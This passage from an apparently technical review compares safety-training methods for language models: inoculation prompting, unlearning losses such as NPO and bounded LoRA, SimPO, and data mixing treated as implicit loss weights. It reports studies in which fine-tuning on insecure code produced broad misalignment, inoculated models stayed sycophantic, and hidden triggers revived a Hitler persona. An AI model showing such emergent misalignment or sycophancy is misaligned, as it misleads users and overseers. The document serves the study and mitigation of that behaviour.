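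### What later tests of inoculation found

The results have not transferred reliably. In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, a nearly identical evil-assistant instruction removed less than half of the general misalignment. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) repeated seven of the original setups, mostly with weaker models. For insecure code, an instruction describing general misalignment did not work, while one asking for insecure code did.

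Riché and Warncke also questioned why the method works. A model trained with a fixed instruction can learn to show the traits in its training data, wanted or unwanted, only when that instruction is present. If this explains the effect, unrelated text should work too, and in some setups, some fixed sentences with no connection to the unwanted trait did partly suppress it. Riché and Warncke then replaced the fixed instruction with thousands of rephrasings so that the model could not rely on exact words. This often restored the wanted trait, but usually the unwanted one as well. They used one seed per result, so small differences may be due to chance.

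*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a test with three seeds on each of three models. Each cell below shows leakage of the unwanted trait, from 0 to 1, followed by retention of the wanted trait. In the last row, an invented word replaces the written instruction.

| Training prompt | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 / 89.7% | 0.769 / 94.5% | 0.425 / 49.5% |
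| Fixed instruction | 0.285 / 19.3% | 0.194 / 14.3% | 0.424 / 25.8% |
| Rephrased instructions | 0.645 / 71.7% | 0.220 / 23.2% | 0.564 / 45.2% |
| Invented word | 0.119 / 98.5% | 0.120 / 89.2% | 0.216 / 48.8% |

The fixed instruction reduced leakage on Qwen and Gemma but removed most of the wanted trait. On OLMo it halved retention of that trait without reducing leakage. Rephrasing on Qwen had the effect that Riché and Warncke describe. The number of rephrasings therefore works like a loss weight that trades one trait against the other. The invented word did much better on this task, though the method's designers ran the comparison.

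Other results depend on what counts as success. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the mathematics task with agreeable answers so that shortcuts would not help, and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake. More encouragingly, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* applied the method to three base models with 6.9 billion parameters, two of which had been pretrained to be better aligned. Strong instructions cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in all three. The alignment pretraining had no measurable effect on this reduction, so at least these two methods can be combined without balancing them.

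Low misalignment on ordinary questions can also hide large differences between seeds. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on innocuous personal facts that matched Hitler's biography, and used an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying as the inoculation. Without this instruction, the models named themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts in the training format. The instruction suppressed this in nine of ten seeds. But when the researchers added an instruction to be funny when roleplaying, some of those nine models never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time. A developer who trained and tested only one model could have seen either result. Training on answers the model itself wrote under the inoculation instruction reduced such effects in GPT-4.1 but did not eliminate them.

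Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with a small set of frozen parameters that already produce the unwanted trait, and remove these parameters after training. This worked in three setups where prompts could not produce the trait, including one where the trait was a new cipher. It also meant that far fewer prompts unexpectedly brought the trait back. The basic version kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Versions that kept more brought back some of the unexpected triggers, so choosing a version still involves a trade-off.

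### Giving the forget loss a floor

Unlearning by gradient ascent shows what happens when the main loss itself has no natural stopping point. If $p$ is the model's probability for a text it should forget, training minimizes $\ln p$, which has no lower limit. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, trace the instability to the gradient at the model's outputs. For a correct token $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the raw output scores is

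$$\pi - e_y$$

where $\pi$ is the list of probabilities and $e_y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Ordinary training moves $\pi$ toward $e_y$, so the gradient shrinks to zero. Gradient ascent pushes the correct token's probability toward zero instead, where the gradient still has a length of at least 1. The push continues however much the model has forgotten, and the parameters can grow without limit. Garg and colleagues found excessive growth even with a retain loss.

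Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the loss to

$$\frac{2}{\beta} \ln\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for the same text. This loss cannot go below zero. Its derivative with respect to $\ln p$, which measures how hard training pushes, is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ with $r = p/p_{\text{ref}}$.

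| Loss | Push at $r = 1$ | Push at $r = 0.1$ | Push at $r = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| NPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.48 | 0.00002 |

The setting $\beta$ determines how soon the push fades, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In a 50-token answer, $r = 10^{-10}$ means that each token has become only 37% less likely on average, so with the same $\beta$, the push fades after a smaller change per token in long texts than in short ones. NPO's loss has a safer shape than gradient ascent's, but NPO still needs a reference model and a tuned $\beta$.

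NPO's loss also doesn't cover other text. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Agrawal and Huang, 2025) reports results for the organizers' baselines in a 2025 unlearning competition, using a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. The task score combines forgetting with retention, and the privacy score measures how hard it is to tell which texts the model had trained on. Before unlearning, the model scored 50.9% on general knowledge.

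| Method | Task score | Privacy score | General knowledge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.912 | 26.9% | 0.394 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 0.382 | 34.8% | 0.243 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 0 | 0.916 | 26.9% | 0.395 |
| NPO | 0.021 | 0.080 | 46.3% | 0.188 |

NPO did far less damage to general knowledge but almost completely failed at the task. Gradient ascent reduced the model to guessing, yet its final score was twice NPO's because a ruined model reveals little about its training data. Tuning on the final score would therefore favor the ruined model. Each method has only one result here, and Wang and colleagues' comparison at matched ability showed how much retain weights can change this ranking.

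Garg and colleagues keep the original forget loss and instead limit how much the parameters can change. They train a LoRA matrix $AB^\top$ but pass each entry through a bounded function such as tanh or a sine. With tanh, no weight can change by more than 1. This prevents unbounded growth in the modified layers, but weights in a large model are typically only a few hundredths in size, so the bound alone would still allow severe damage. The method therefore keeps the retain loss and a weight $\lambda$ on forgetting. The sine version also requires choosing a frequency, and higher frequencies worked better.

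They report large gains on three benchmarks and on models from 125 million to 8 billion parameters, which is good evidence of transfer. The size of the gains is harder to judge. Their forgetting score on the fictional-authors benchmark improved by orders of magnitude, but that score is a p-value, which can change enormously after a modest change in the model. They also took the competitors' scores for one main comparison on this benchmark from earlier papers, so the methods were not tuned equally.

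### Preference losses without a reference model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of a better answer $y_w$ relative to that of a worse one $y_l$, measuring both against the reference model. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) removes the reference model and minimizes

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\ln \pi(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\ln \pi(y_l) - \gamma\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Dividing by length keeps long answers from counting more simply because they have more tokens. The margin $\gamma$ sets how much more probable the better answer should be.

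SimPO saves the memory and compute for a second model, but it has two settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, while DPO has one. Let $\Delta$ be the preferred answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's. The gradient that widens this gap is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, this factor is 0.73 when the gap is zero, 0.5 at a gap of 0.5 nats and 0.05 at a gap of 2 nats. Doubling $\gamma$ moves the gap at which the factor is 0.5 to 1 nat per token, or 100 nats in total for two 100-token answers.

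SimPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. If the better answer drops from $-1$ to $-2$ nats per token and the worse one from $-1$ to $-4$, the gap reaches 2 and the loss is nearly zero, although the model has moved far from its starting point. DPO can also lower both probabilities because its loss depends on a difference too, but its reference model at least sets the starting point for each pair. SimPO relies on the learning rate, the length of training and the variety of the data to limit drift. Dropping the reference model is safest when the main signal is hard to exploit, as is also the case when reasoning models are trained without a KL penalty.

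### Where the weights went

These designs remove explicit weights, but a skeptic could say they only move them. For mixed training data, this is literally true. If a share $s$ of equally long examples are safety examples, the average loss is

$$(1-s)\,L_{\text{task}} + s\,L_{\text{safety}}$$

which is the same as a safety weight of $s/(1-s)$. A 5% share is a weight of 0.053, and a 50% share is a weight of 1. If the safety answers are twice as long and the code averages over tokens, the weight roughly doubles.

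The share of mixed-in data can still be easier to choose than a KL weight. Safety examples and task examples usually have different prompts, so a large model can fit both, as in the example with separate parameters. In the earlier comparison, Kaczér and colleagues' 5% share left the narrow behavior almost intact, while the KL penalty directly opposed it.

But a flat curve can also mean that the test misses the problem. Dubiński and colleagues tested mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations, and on standard questions the share of insecure code seemed unimportant. But when prompts asked for answers formatted like code, GPT-4o showed 22.3% misalignment at a 20% share, almost as much as at a 90% share (with at least three seeds for each share). Changing the order of the data had a much larger effect. When they trained on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations,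 misalignment on the code-format prompts fell to 0.41%. The amounts of data differed, so the comparison is not exact, but the order of training is clearly another setting that affects safety.

A filter threshold also acts as a weight of 0 or 1 on each document. Tuning it can take much more compute than tuning a loss weight because each new threshold requires another pretraining run. The five models in the filtering table took about five times the compute of one, whereas a KL sweep repeats only the fine-tuning. Developers can test the filter itself on labeled documents with little compute, but those tests don't measure how much the finished model will have learned.

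Stopping time and learning rate can also have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose training minimizes $(x-1)^2$ alone, starting from $x=0$ with a learning rate of 0.01. Each step removes 2% of the remaining distance to 1. The last column gives the weight on an $x^2$ penalty that would produce the same result in a fully trained model.

| Steps | Resulting $x$ | Equivalent penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
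| 10 | 0.18 | 4.5 |
| 35 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 115 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Doubling the learning rate gives nearly the same results in half the steps. A developer who drops the penalty but stops training at step 35 is in effect setting its weight to about 1.

This substitution appears in the experiments too. Wichers and colleagues saw signs in two of their settings that inoculation weakens with longer training, perhaps because the model stops attending to the instruction. Agrawal and Huang's competition entry trained only the first six layers of a one-billion-parameter model and a seven-billion-parameter one, and raised the retain weight automatically as the retain loss rose. It placed second for the smaller model, but the larger model's general knowledge score fell from 50.9% to 27.5%. They attribute the drop to overfitting to the final dataset, which was twice as large as the public one, and conclude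 that larger models need fewer updates. They could not have seen a similar drop in the smaller model, because its score before unlearning was only about 27%, close to guessing.

The comparisons rarely give each design the same chance. Riché and colleagues come closest, in the nine experiments described earlier, which covered five model families. They picked the best KL weight in each experiment and, in the four on emergent misalignment, the best of three instructions for inoculation prompting. They based both choices on the reported scores, which favors the older methods over their own adapters. Inoculation prompting beat the KL penalty on average, but the confidence intervals were wide and the ranking varied considerably between experiments. The most direct test of transfer is still Kaczér and colleagues' larger model, on which mixed-in data and the KL penalty both reduced general misalignment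 without retuning.
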